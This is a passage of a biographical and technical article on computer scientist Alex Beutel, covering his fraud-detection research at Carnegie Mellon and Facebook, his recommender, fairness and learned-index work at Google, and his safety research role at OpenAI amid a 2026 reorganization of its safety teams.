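# Alex Beutel: career and research at Carnegie Mellon, Google and OpenAI

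## Posts, current role and public statements

Alex Beutel is a computer scientist. In June 2026, when he last described his job publicly, he was leading safety research at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2016, spent the next seven years at Google and moved to OpenAI in June 2023. His research ranges from catching fake "likes" on Facebook to training language models to be harder to trick.

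His doctoral work treats a platform as a graph, a set of points (such as users and pages) joined by links (such as likes or follows). At Google he worked on recommender systems, software that chooses and ranks items such as videos for each user, and on classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes such as toxic and not toxic. Reinforcement learning recurs in his Google and OpenAI papers. In this kind of training, a model tries actions and is adjusted towards those that score a higher reward.

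Most of the available information about Beutel's career comes from Beutel himself. The table is based on his CV, the fullest source, which he last updated on 26 May 2025.

| Dates | Place | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Aug. 2007 – May 2011 | Duke University | Undergraduate, computer science and physics |
| Aug. 2011 – May 2016 | Carnegie Mellon University | Doctoral student, computer science |
| Summers of 2012 and 2013 | Facebook | Intern |
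| June – Aug. 2014 | Microsoft | Intern, Cloud and Information Service Lab |
| May – Aug. 2015 | Google | Research intern |
| Aug. 2016 – Oct. 2017 | Google | Research scientist |
| Oct. 2017 – April 2019 | Google | Senior research scientist |
| April 2019 – April 2021 | Google | Staff research scientist, tech lead, manager |
| April 2021 – June 2023 | Google | Senior staff research scientist, tech lead, manager |
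| June 2023 onwards | OpenAI | Member of technical staff, tech lead, manager |

In the Facebook row, the first internship almost certainly ended in August 2012. Beutel's CV dates it from May 2012 to August 2013, which would include the entire second internship.

### Duke and Carnegie Mellon

Beutel's first research job, in 2009, was in a neutrino physics group at Duke. He then worked on networks with Xiaowei Yang and, from January 2010, on computational geometry with Pankaj Agarwal. In his geometry work, he and his co-authors used graphics chips to turn scattered height measurements into a regular terrain grid. Their paper won the 2010 best-paper award at ACM GIS, a conference on geographic information systems. He graduated in 2011 with highest distinction in computer science.

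Beutel's advisers at Carnegie Mellon were Christos Faloutsos, who studies patterns in very large graphs, and Alex Smola, a machine-learning researcher. Both sat on his thesis committee, along with Geoff Gordon and Philip Yu. His dissertation was about user behavior modeling, which means predicting or explaining what people do on a platform from records of their actions. His CV lists the dissertation under two titles, "Understanding User Behavior through Large-Scale Graph Analysis" in the education section and "User Behavior Modeling with Large-Scale Graph Analysis" in the list of papers.

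Beutel's internships contributed directly to this work. According to his homepage, he worked on two teams at Facebook, Site Integrity and News Feed Ranking. On Site Integrity, he looked for synchronized attacks in which groups of accounts gave pages fake likes. A patent on detecting such "lockstep" behavior, issued in July 2015, names him and Wanhong Xu as inventors. On News Feed Ranking, he studied the quality of information in the News Feed and how content spread. At Microsoft, he worked on distributing the training of recommender systems across many machines.

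Two fellowships paid for much of his doctorate: a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship, which he says was worth $132,000 over five years, and a Facebook fellowship worth $79,202 for 2013–2014. His dissertation was runner-up for the 2017 doctoral dissertation award of SIGKDD, the Association for Computing Machinery's data-mining group. *FRAUDAR*, a fraud-detection paper he wrote with Bryan Hooi and others, won the best-paper award at SIGKDD's 2016 conference. An earlier paper with Meng Jiang and others was a finalist for that award in 2014.

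Beutel's awards are the easiest part of his record to check because others gave them. His own list of his work, *Alex Beutel's Research*, points to an announcement by Carnegie Mellon's database group for the dissertation prize and to a separate page for the Facebook fellowship. The patent can be looked up by its public number.

### Google

In February and March 2016, Beutel gave the same talk on modeling large graphs at seven places, including Google Research. He joined Google that August.

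He rose three ranks in under five years. By his account, he co-founded the Responsible ML (machine learning) team in Google Research, was its research lead, and built it up to more than 15 researchers and engineers, not counting product and program managers. He directly managed about half of them. His homepage instead says he was "co-leading" a Responsible ML team.

The CV groups the team's work into three areas. The first was fairness in the classifiers that enforce a platform's policies, which meant measuring whether they treat groups of people differently and reducing the gap. The second was recommendation and ranking, including fairness to the people who produce the items and the quality and diversity of what users see. The third was robustness, or how well a system keeps working when inputs are unusual or chosen to make it fail. This area included his role as safety research lead for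 Bard, the chatbot Google released in 2023 in response to ChatGPT. The CV gives no separate dates for the Bard role, only the words "most recently", so it seems to have come near the end of his time at Google.

Beutel says that, outside the team's remit, he led research for YouTube's first neural sequential recommender, which takes into account the order in which a person watched videos. He also worked on learned indexes, which use machine learning to find records in a database faster.

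Beutel's CV and homepage both credit him with more than 50 "launches" at Google. The figure is hard to interpret because a launch can be a new system or a modest change to an old one, and he does not break the total down or say how many people worked on each. Some evidence supports the general claim that the research reached products. His publication list cites Google Research's review of 2019 for two cases: a large-scale production recommender incorporated one of the fairness methods, and another method improved classifiers of toxic comments that were already in use. The total number of launches, the team's size and his share in founding it rest on his own account.

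Companies rarely publish their internal organization, so such facts usually come from a CV. His papers are firmer evidence of his work than his job descriptions, but co-authorship makes his own contribution harder to identify. As of May 2025, his CV listed 51 refereed conference papers, 21 workshop papers and 8 journal articles, all co-authored. His undergraduate and doctoral theses are the only written works listed under his name alone.

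### OpenAI and the July 2026 reorganization

Beutel has given two different descriptions of his OpenAI job, about a year apart. In May 2025 he wrote that he led the company's safety research teams, which worked on safety training, robustness, safety reasoning and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). He added that he had "a particular focus right now on robustness and agents", agents being AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

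On 29 June 2026, his homepage still listed him as leading "our Safety Research efforts and teams". The areas listed were safety training, robustness, oversight, interpretability and model policy. Oversight (roughly, checking what models do) and model policy (roughly, the rules for how they should behave) were new, and "safety reasoning" had been removed. The change could reflect a wider job or just a rewritten sentence. *IH-Challenge*, a March 2026 paper by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues on training models to rank conflicting instructions, lists him among its OpenAI authors, which is independent evidence that he was at the company that year.

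Less than two weeks after that version of the homepage, OpenAI reorganized the teams around him. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, relays a WIRED report that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and had taken over safety systems from Lilian Weng in 2024. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Her role expanded to vice president of research and safety, a new post overseeing both functions. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent successor. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research lead.

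According to WIRED, Chen attributed the move to increasing demands on safety. He wrote that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. He wanted safety staff to have a say earlier in decisions about models and launches. It is debatable whether moving safety under research achieves this, since it can bring safety staff into decisions sooner but also leaves them answering to an executive responsible for research progress.

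In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the departures of Heidecke, chief futurist Joshua Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, now described as "our head of safety" rather than interim head.

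The people involved were close colleagues of Beutel. His 2025 CV lists six OpenAI papers co-written with Heidecke. Achiam, Agarwal, Jain and Glaese each appear on one work with him, which for Jain and Glaese is *Deliberative Alignment*, a 2024 paper on training models to reason about safety rules. But Axios did not list Beutel among the departures, and the spokesperson's statement concerned areas of risk that do not match the ones on his homepage. His absence from the list is weak evidence that he stayed, and no evidence about his title. The June 2026 description is the latest found, but it predates the reorganization, so it does not show whether he still leads the same teams or whom he reports to.

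### Stated aims, talks and the paper on AI agents

Beutel states his purpose most plainly in the summary at the top of his CV, where he says he wants to develop "new machine learning and algorithmic techniques that meaningfully improve user experiences". He names user modeling and responsible machine learning as the areas where he has done most. He includes personalized recommenders and fraud detection in user modeling, and fairness, robustness and safety in responsible machine learning. In the entry for OpenAI, he describes the goal there as "improving safety and alignment of OpenAI's models for real users". Both statements focus on the people who use a product, but they are typical of CVs and don't show whether he has a theory of AI risk.

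He has spoken often, mostly at workshops, companies and universities. In March 2023, shortly before leaving Google, he returned to Duke to give an alumni lecture called "Building ML for All" and a guest lecture in an algorithms course, "My Journey to Responsible ML". That November and December, by then at OpenAI, he gave a talk called "Practical Robustness" at two research workshops, one on adversarial testing of generative AI and one on models that learn from few or no examples. In May 2024 he gave "Toward Safe and Robust AGI" at a Netflix workshop on personalization, recommendation and search. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The subjects of his talks moved from recommendation and fairness towards safety, but the lists give only titles, venues and dates, not what he argued.

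According to Beutel's publication list, MIT Technology Review has covered three of his papers: a 2021 study, led by Alexander D'Amour, of why models that do equally well in tests can behave differently in use; a study of whether ChatGPT treats users differently depending on their names; and a method for automating red teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its failures.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, is the closest thing to a policy position with his name on it. It covers AI systems that can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision. The paper divides responsibility among the model's developer, the company that builds and runs a system on top of the model, and the user, and proposes seven practices for keeping such systems safe and accountable.

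Some of the seven practices apply before an agent starts work. Someone should test whether it suits the task, limit its actions, require human approval for the most consequential ones, and set sensible default behavior, such as asking the user when a goal is unclear. Others apply while the agent runs. People should be able to follow what it is doing and shut it down at any time, and a second AI system can monitor it automatically. The remaining practice is to make each agent traceable to someone who can be held accountable for the harm it does.

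The white paper presents these as a starting point and raises open questions about each one. For example, approval offers no protection if the person approving has no time to check properly. Beutel is listed fourteenth of sixteen authors, after Yonadav Shavit, Agarwal and others, and the order does not show which parts he wrote. He put his name to the proposals, but it is hard to say more about his own views on governing AI.

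## Fraud detection tested on data from large platforms

In his dissertation, *User Behavior Modeling with Large-Scale Graph Analysis* (2016), Beutel used records of what users liked, followed, rated or bought to predict ordinary users' behavior and find fraudsters. He called normal and abnormal behavior "two sides of the same coin" and argued that the same modeling techniques could improve both recommendation and fraud detection.

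The dissertation has one part on each job and a third on training large models across many machines. Beutel described all the work as collaborative. He singled out Wanhong Xu, a mentor during his first summer at Facebook, whose intuition about fraud was the foundation for much of Beutel's later research.

Beutel treats fraud as a set of paid links in a graph. A business that sells fake likes has few accounts and many customers, so it has to reuse its accounts. This creates a dense block in the graph, where a group of accounts all link to the same pages. But honest communities also create dense blocks, since fans of a football team, for example, may well like the same twenty pages.

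### Likes in lockstep

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) used the timing of likes to distinguish fraud from real fans' activity. Football fans find their pages over months or years, whereas a seller of fake likes has to deliver an order quickly. The paper defined lockstep behavior as at least *n* accounts liking the same *m* pages, with all the likes for any one page falling inside a short time window. The team also included Venkatesan Guruswami and Faloutsos at Carnegie Mellon and Christopher Palow at Facebook.

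Each page has its own time window, so an attacker's work for one customer in January and another in July can still count as part of the same pattern. Under the working definition, an account only has to fit the pattern on a set share of the pages, such as 90%.

Checking every combination of accounts and pages is hopeless in a graph of Facebook's size. CopyCatch instead searches outward from single likes:

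1. Pick a like at random. Its page and time are the first guess.
2. Keep the pages and time windows fixed, and collect the accounts that fit them.
3. Keep the accounts fixed. Move each page's window to the average time at which these accounts liked it, and choose the *m* pages that most of them liked in step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the group stops changing, or for a set number of rounds.

At Facebook, the team ran up to 5,000 of these searches at once on a cluster of more than 1,000 machines. Their largest dataset held 10.4 billion likes. When the amount of data grew more than tenfold, the running time only doubled.

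Accuracy was much harder to measure because nobody had a list of which likes were fake. Training a classifier on known attacks would not have solved this. Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues point out in *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks* that such methods miss attacks the platform's staff overlooked when labeling the data. CopyCatch runs without labels, but the team still needed a way to check its results.

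The team first repeated the search 20 times from different random likes. After the eleventh run, only 13% of the accounts caught in each run were new on average. The team took this as a sign that they had found most of the attacks in the data, but it suggests only that they had found most of those that fit their definition, since repeating the search would not find other kinds of attack.

They then planted 20 attacks in an artificial graph with 410 million links. One run caught nearly all the accounts in the larger attacks and no innocent ones, but it did poorly on the smallest attacks, which used 50 accounts on 25 pages. The team built these attacks to match their own definition, so the test shows that the search works but doesn't show whether real attackers behave this way.

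The best evidence is a manual check of 22 groups chosen at random from those CopyCatch caught in February 2013. Investigators found deceit behind all 22. Malicious browser extensions accounted for 13 and fake accounts for 5. The other four involved stolen credentials (2), malware in the operating system (1) and social engineering, or tricking people into cooperating (1). This result is encouraging, but with a sample of 22, by the usual 95% standard, as many as one in eight of the groups caught could still have been innocent. The check also didn't measure how many attacks CopyCatch missed.

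The check also showed that most of the attacks came from real people's compromised accounts. That matters because Facebook penalized the accounts it caught by removing some of their likes from the past month and blocking them from liking pages for the next month.

Facebook ran CopyCatch regularly and, according to Beutel, relied on it for years. The company also received the resulting patent, *Detection of lockstep behavior*, which defines user content to include product reviews as well as likes. The number of accounts caught per run fell over one period of about three months. The team interpreted this as a decline in fake likes, but the number would also have fallen if attackers had learned to avoid detection.

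Beutel and colleagues calculated how many likes an attacker could place without being detected, assuming a simple "greedy" attacker who uses as many accounts as possible on each page in turn. They illustrated the calculation with limits of 20 accounts, 5 pages and one week (Facebook's real limits are secret). Under their formula, someone with 1,000 accounts and 100 customers could place 5,824 likes at once, instead of the 100,000 the accounts could otherwise supply. After that, each page could gain only about three likes a day.

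A cleverer attacker might do better, but finding the best strategy is a version of the Zarankiewicz problem, a question about graphs posed in 1951 that had no general solution when the paper appeared. Some sellers of fake likes make their accounts look ordinary by spreading the likes over long periods and liking popular pages as well.

### Ratings and odd raters

The recommendation part of the dissertation includes CoBaFi (2014), a model directly relevant to such disguises. It predicts ratings and groups suspicious raters at the same time. Beutel developed it with Kenton Murray, Faloutsos and Smola.

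Many earlier models assumed that ratings follow a bell curve. That works badly for an unreliable hard disk, which gets five stars from people whose disk works and one star from people whose disk failed. CoBaFi has one setting for how popular an item is and another for whether its ratings cluster in the middle or at the extremes. It also sorts users and items into groups with similar tastes or ratings. Spammers who behave very differently from everyone else should end up in their own group, where they have little influence on other people's recommendations, while those who blend in can't do much damage.

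To test this, Beutel and his co-authors created 100 fake accounts that gave one star to 31 well-liked products in Amazon data. CoBaFi put 83% of the fake accounts in one group and all the attacked products in another. The team then simulated hijacked accounts, a harder case, by adding one-star ratings of 85 highly rated films to the accounts of 99 randomly chosen real users in Netflix data. These accounts also contained their owners' genuine ratings, about 209 each on average, but CoBaFi still put most of the accounts in a few groups.

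CoBaFi grouped the spammers together, but its predictions for the attacked films still got worse. Its average error, which measures how improbable the real ratings were under the model, rose from 0.97 to 1.29. A standard model's error rose from 1.24 to 1.31, so CoBaFi lost nearly all of its advantage. These results support using CoBaFi to find unusual raters more than relying on its recommendations during an attack.

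### Fraud behind camouflage

Neither CopyCatch nor CoBaFi comes with a guarantee against an attacker who knows how it works. Hooi, Song and colleagues, including Beutel, Neil Shah, Kijung Shin and Faloutsos, set out to provide one in *FRAUDAR* (2016). They wrote that the local search in CopyCatch, Beutel's earlier method, might not withstand intelligent adversaries.

FRAUDAR gives every set *S* of accounts and products a score:

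g(S) = f(S) / |S|

Here |S| is the number of accounts and products in the set S, and f(S) is their total suspiciousness. In the simplest case, f(S) is the number of links inside the set. A platform can also give some links more weight than others, or add weight for an account it already has reason to suspect. Dividing by |S| keeps the largest set from automatically scoring highest.

Suppose 4 accounts each review the same 3 products. Together they form a block with 12 links and 7 members, so if each link has a weight of 1, the block's score is 12/7, or about 1.71. If the accounts also review dozens of honest products to look normal, the score doesn't change, because those reviews lie outside the block.

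If all 4 accounts also review the same bestseller, adding it to the block gives 16 links and 8 members, which raises the score to 2 and makes an innocent product look like part of the fraud. FRAUDAR therefore gives less weight to links to popular items, counting a link to an item with *d* links as 1/log(d + 5). If the 3 products have no other reviews and the bestseller has 1,000, the original block scores about 0.78 with natural logarithms. Adding the bestseller lowers the score to about 0.76, so FRAUDAR leaves it out.

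The weight has to depend on the item's popularity, not the account's activity. Otherwise fraudsters could lower the weight of their own links by reviewing more items.

To find the block, FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the account or product that contributes least to the total. It records the score after each removal and returns the set that scored highest. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of links.

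FRAUDAR may not find the best possible set, but Hooi and colleagues proved that its result always scores at least half as much. If the best possible score is g*, every member of the best set must contribute at least g*, or dropping that member would raise the score. FRAUDAR always removes the smallest contributor, so just before it first removes a member of the best set, everything still in the graph contributes at least g*. Adding up those contributions counts each link at most twice, so the score at that point is at least g*/2.

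This guarantee limits how much fraud can stay hidden. In a graph of TripAdvisor reviews, 50 fake accounts working for 100 to 1,000 businesses could avoid detection only by posting fewer than 2% of the possible reviews. The calculation assumes that at least half of each of these businesses' reviews are fake, so the guarantee is weaker for a popular business that buys a few fake reviews. The limit also depends on the graph, because a fraudulent block much sparser than the densest honest one will probably go unnoticed.

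In tests with fraud planted in Amazon data, FRAUDAR scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and completeness when the fake accounts had posted at least 4% of the possible reviews. This held with random camouflage, camouflage aimed at popular products, hijacked accounts and no camouflage.

The team also ran FRAUDAR on a Twitter graph from July 2009 with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. FRAUDAR flagged a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed. The block contained nearly 12 million follows, 68% of the number possible.

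To check the result, the team took random samples from both sides of the block and compared them with accounts that FRAUDAR had not flagged. One comparison group was random, and the other had follower counts similar to those of the flagged accounts. The labelers did not know which group an account came from. They looked for scam or malware links, bot-like behavior, and accounts that no longer existed or Twitter had suspended.

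| Group | Accounts checked | Fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged followers | 125 | 57% |
| Flagged accounts they followed | 125 | 40% |
| Not flagged, similar follower count | 100 | 25% |
| Not flagged, random | 100 | 12% |

The FRAUDAR check is a better test than the manual check of CopyCatch because it has comparison groups. It also kept the evidence separate, since FRAUDAR used only the follows and the labelers used only profiles and tweets. The flagged accounts differed clearly from the comparison groups, but the labels are rough. People delete accounts for many reasons, and a quarter of the accounts with similar follower counts also met the criteria. Many flagged accounts didn't meet them, and the check can't show whether those accounts were innocent or well disguised.

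The team also searched for tweets advertising TweepMe and TweeterGetter, two services that sold followers. Such tweets came from 41% of the flagged followers, 26% of the accounts they followed, and almost none of the comparison accounts. Excluding accounts with unavailable profiles raises the followers' figure to 62%. The paper's abstract says a majority of the detected accounts had such tweets, but this is true only of the followers, and only with that exclusion.

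Follows alone can't settle many of these cases, so several related projects used evidence that is harder to fake. CrossSpot, a 2015 method by Meng Jiang, Beutel and others, can combine links with times and internet addresses. On Tencent Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, it found 225 accounts that had reposted one message 27,313 times in 200 minutes from two addresses. EdgeCentric, a 2016 method by Shah, Beutel and others, looks for anomalies in the information attached to links. Beutel reports that the online retailer Flipkart put it into production.

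## Recommendation and fairness experiments at Google

The fraud detectors worked on records of what users had already done. A recommender system also shapes its own records, because users can only click on what it shows them. If an old recommender never showed a good video, the logs contain no evidence that anyone would have liked it.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018) addresses this problem at YouTube. Minmin Chen, Beutel and Paul Covington are its equal first authors, and they presented it at the WSDM conference in 2019. On his CV, Beutel says he led research on this use of reinforcement learning. The last author, Ed Chi, was Beutel's most frequent collaborator at Google and co-wrote 22 of the 51 conference papers on the CV.

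### Learning from an older recommender's choices

YouTube had many programs that proposed videos and a separate model that ranked the proposals. The team used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train one of the proposing programs, a neural network that chose from millions of videos. They gave no reward for a video that the user didn't click. For a clicked video, they added up the rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours.

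REINFORCE normally learns from the choices of the model it is training. At YouTube, the logs came from earlier versions of the model and from other recommenders. This biases training, because a mediocre video shown often can collect more total reward than an excellent one shown rarely.

The team demonstrated the effect in a simulation with ten items, each giving a reward equal to its number, from 1 to 10. The old recommender favors the worst items and picks item 1 ten times as often as item 10. Without a correction, the new recommender ends up picking each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old one picked it. By that formula, it picks items 5 and 6 about 14% of the time each, and item 10, the best, less than 5% of the time.

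The remedy is importance weighting, which gives each logged choice a weight of

π / β

Here π is the chance that the new recommender would pick the item, and β is the chance that the old one would. If the old recommender picked a video 1% of the time and the new one would pick it 3% of the time, each logged example of that video counts three times. With these weights, the simulated recommender learns to pick item 10 every time.

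The team didn't know β because the logs mixed the choices of many systems, some of them outside its control, so it trained part of the network to estimate β. When β is tiny, the weights can become so large that a few chance clicks dominate training, so the team capped the weights at about 20. It also ignored how the old and new recommenders would differ later in a user's session. Both shortcuts leave some bias but make training more stable.

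This correction suits a recommender that picks one video, but YouTube shows several at once. If the recommender makes K random picks, a video has a chance of 1 − (1 − π)^K of appearing at least once. The team wanted to raise this chance, so they multiplied each update by the rate at which it grows with π:

K(1 − π)^(K−1)

With K = 16, the multiplier is about 13.8 for a video that the recommender picks 1% of the time, so training promotes the video strongly if it earns a good reward. For a video picked 50% of the time (π = 0.5), the multiplier is about 0.0005. That video is already almost certain to appear, and promoting it further would only take probability away from other good videos.

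The formula relies on two assumptions: a user engages with at most one of the videos on offer, and each video's value doesn't depend on the others. Neither assumption holds on real pages. For example, two nearly identical videos are worth less together than the formula implies.

The team then ran A/B tests, which compare users who get a new version with users who get the old one.

| Change | Compared with | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
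|---|---|---|---|
| Training on some randomized recommendations | No randomized recommendations | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Standard correction (π / β) | No correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction, K = 16 | Standard correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| K = 1 | K = 16 | −0.66% | Not reported |
| Weights capped at about 148 | Weights capped at about 20 | −0.52% | Not reported |

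The gains cannot be added together, because successful changes went into the production system and became the baseline for later tests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point. The test with K = 1 checks the main result because it effectively switches the top-K correction off, and most of the gain disappeared in that test.

The standard correction also nearly tripled the share of proposals from outside the items the old model favored. This is good evidence that it weakened the "rich get richer" effect in the logs.

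It is harder to tell whether users were better off. Chen and colleagues took it as a sign of more enjoyment when people watched more videos in about the same total time, but they also counted it as an improvement when people later spent more time on slightly fewer videos. Either interpretation could be right, but together they show how loosely clicks and viewing time track satisfaction. The tests lasted days, so they can't show whether people were glad of the extra viewing months later.

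Tests on stored data have had more mixed results. In *Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2021), the correction did not improve a standard ranking score. This is not surprising, because a score based on old logs is higher when recommendations match those of the old recommender. On a score adjusted for this, the correction helped predict clicks but not purchases, which were too rare for stable weights.

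Researchers are still working on that instability. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) includes a method to minimize it. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on Chen and colleagues' work and applies the weights across several steps of a session, which the YouTube team had avoided.

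### Ranking items from different groups

A recommender can please its users on average and still be unfair to some of the people who supply its items. For example, if a social network ranks one group's posts too low, fewer people see them. Beutel studied this problem with Jilin Chen, who co-wrote 12 of the conference papers on Beutel's CV. Beutel later studied first-person fairness at OpenAI, which concerns fairness to the user rather than to the people who supply the items.

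A fairness metric compares how a system performs for, or treats, different groups. For a classifier, a common metric compares error rates, such as how often it flags harmless comments from each group as toxic. Error rates are harder to apply to a ranking, which orders items rather than giving a yes-or-no answer for each. An item with a 60% predicted chance of a click could be at the top of one list and the bottom of another, depending on the other items.

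Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore looked at two items at a time. Their basic measure, pairwise accuracy, is the chance that the system scores an item the user clicked above a relevant item the user didn't click. They calculated it separately for clicked items from each group, in two versions:

- **Within-group accuracy** uses pairs in which both items come from the same group.
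- **Between-group accuracy** uses pairs in which the items come from different groups.

The between-group version shows whether the system ranks one group's items below the other's even when users want them. In an invented example, users clicked a majority item over a minority item in 100 pairs, and the system ranked the clicked item higher in 80 of them. In another 100 pairs, users clicked the minority item, and the system ranked it higher in 59. The majority items have an advantage of 80/59 − 1, or about 36%.

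Ordinary logs would distort these numbers because people click more on items near the top. For a small share of requests, the team picked two relevant items at random and showed them in the second and third positions, in random order. They used half of the resulting pairs for training and the other half for measurement.

To reduce the gap, they added a penalty to the usual training objective:

prediction error + |Corr(A, B)|

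For each pair, A is how far the clicked item's score exceeds the other item's, and B is the clicked item's group. The penalty is zero when A and B are uncorrelated, so the system is penalized for predicting users' preferences better in one group than in the other. The penalty doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, but it is easy to add to an existing recommender.

The team tested the method on a large production recommender, which they did not name. The group they were concerned about made up about 0.2% of the items. The team published only how much higher the accuracy was for the other items, without giving the accuracy for either group.

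| Pairwise accuracy | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|
| Between groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| Within groups | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |

The between-group gap nearly closed, partly because accuracy fell for the majority items. The within-group gap, which the penalty did not target, grew slightly. Beutel and colleagues attributed much of this gap to the small group's items, which were so alike that any system would struggle to order them. When they removed the most similar pairs, they found no meaningful difference.

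In most live experiments, overall engagement stayed about the same. But a change that mainly affects 0.2% of the items would barely move a site-wide average, so this result is less reassuring than it sounds.

A metric based on clicks can favor clickbait, so the team compared only items that led to similar engagement after the click. This helps, but nobody can know how much a user would have enjoyed the item they didn't click. The metric also covers only items that reach the ranking stage, so the ranking can pass the test even if an earlier stage unfairly drops a group's items.

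Many people would want a fair system to be calibrated, meaning that users click 40% of the items it gives a 40% chance of a click. Beutel and colleagues proved that a calibrated system can still fail pairwise fairness. Suppose users click 60% of one group's items and 40% of another's, and a system predicts those averages for every item. It is perfectly calibrated for both groups, but it ranks every item from the first group above every item from the second, so a user who wants something from the second group always gets a bad ranking.

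The original recommender had a milder form of this problem. It ranked the small group's items first about as often as users preferred them, but often for the wrong users. After the change, it ranked those items first more often than users clicked on them. The team called this a reasonable trade-off, which it is if the aim is to serve people with minority tastes as well as everyone else. Someone who wants each group's exposure to match average demand would prefer the original system.

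Google put the method into a production recommender, and Beutel's later papers addressed some of the gaps. According to his publication list, these papers include a 2021 study of fairness in recommenders with several components and a 2022 study of why per-user and overall measurements can differ. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites the pairwise paper.

### Fairness without knowing the groups

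The pairwise method requires group labels for at least some items. Companies often lack such information about people or are not allowed to use it. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants about their race or religion.

*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to help disadvantaged groups without identifying them. Preethi Lahoti, then a doctoral student at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, led the work as a Google intern. Her co-authors included Jilin Chen and Chi.

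Their method trains two models against each other. The learner makes the predictions and tries to minimize its error. The adversary sees each example and its correct answer, and gives more weight to the kinds of examples the learner gets wrong. In symbols, the learner minimizes and the adversary maximizes

Σ λ(x, y) × loss(x, y)

where x is what the learner knows about a person, y is the correct answer and λ is the weight. Every weight is at least 1, so the learner can't ignore anyone.

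Suppose a lender's model often rejects reliable borrowers from a few postcodes. The adversary can give those borrowers more weight without knowing their race, and the learner then has to do better on them. In the team's experiments, a very simple adversary worked best. It could find broad regions of error but not isolated outliers, which may be mistakes in the data.

Lahoti and colleagues wanted the best possible result for the worst-off group, an idea they took from the philosopher John Rawls, rather than just a smaller gap between groups. A system can close a gap by getting worse for everyone else, without helping the group that was behind.

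The team tested the method on three public datasets and averaged the results over ten runs. They hid race and sex during training and used them only to check the results. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They also compared the method with MinDiff, which penalizes differences between known groups and comes from an earlier paper by Beutel, Jilin Chen and others. The table gives the AUC for the worst-off group.

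| Dataset | Prediction | Ordinary training | Adversarial reweighting | MinDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income | 0.867 | 0.881 | 0.835 |
| LSAC | Law school admission | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.805 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 0.674 | 0.658 | 0.645 |

The smallest group in the Adult data benefited most, with its AUC rising from 0.875 to 0.942. Overall AUC also rose on Adult and LSAC. MinDiff reduced the differences in false-positive rates that it targets, but on Adult and COMPAS the worst-off group had a lower AUC than under ordinary training.

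The results were weakest on COMPAS, where Lahoti and colleagues reported no notable difference from ordinary training, but the worst-off group's AUC fell by 0.016, twice the gain they reported on LSAC.

They gave two likely reasons, which are also the main conditions under which the method fails. The first is incorrect labels. The adversary doesn't distinguish between the learner's mistakes and errors in the data, so it may push the learner to fit the errors. Performance dropped when the team deliberately corrupted labels in the Adult data. The second is that group membership can't be predicted from the remaining data. A simple model predicted race with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS. These percentages are only a rough guide, because always guessing the largest group can also be accurate.

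A company using the method would face a further problem. Without demographic data, it can't easily check whether the method has helped.

Other researchers can check these results much more easily than the live tests because the data and code are public. Nobody outside Google can rerun the YouTube experiments or see the accuracies behind the pairwise results. The public datasets are small and fixed, though, and can't show how people would react to a new system. Public tests make it easier to find where a method fails, but live tests are better evidence that it works in a product, at least by the measures Google chose.

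### Learned indexes

Beutel also worked on finding records in databases. Databases often use a B-tree, a branching structure that narrows the search step by step. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2017), Kraska, Beutel and colleagues observed that a B-tree in effect predicts where a record sits in a sorted list, so a trained model could do the same job. If the model estimates that 30% of a million records come before the right one, the database starts searching near position 300,000. With numerical keys, the team's indexes were up to about three times as fast as a B-tree and much smaller, but they gained little on text and did not handle new records. On the blog Database Architects (2017), Thomas Neumann asked whether simpler curve-fitting would do, and Stanford DAWN's *Don't Throw Out Your Algorithms Book Just Yet* (2018) showed that a classical hash table could beat the learned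 version. Neumann and Kraska later worked together on a benchmark. In *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (2020), Marcus, Kipf and colleagues used it to confirm the advantage for unchanging data held in memory, but not the original explanation for it. The same year, in *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database*, Abu-Libdeh, Altınbüken and colleagues, including Beutel and Chi, cut the average time for single lookups in Google's Bigtable by 36%, though with random numerical keys, which are easy to predict. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Learned Indexing in RocksDB* (2026), Vashisth, Kemme and colleagues wrote that production systems still did not use learned indexes. In *Synchronized Rebuilds* 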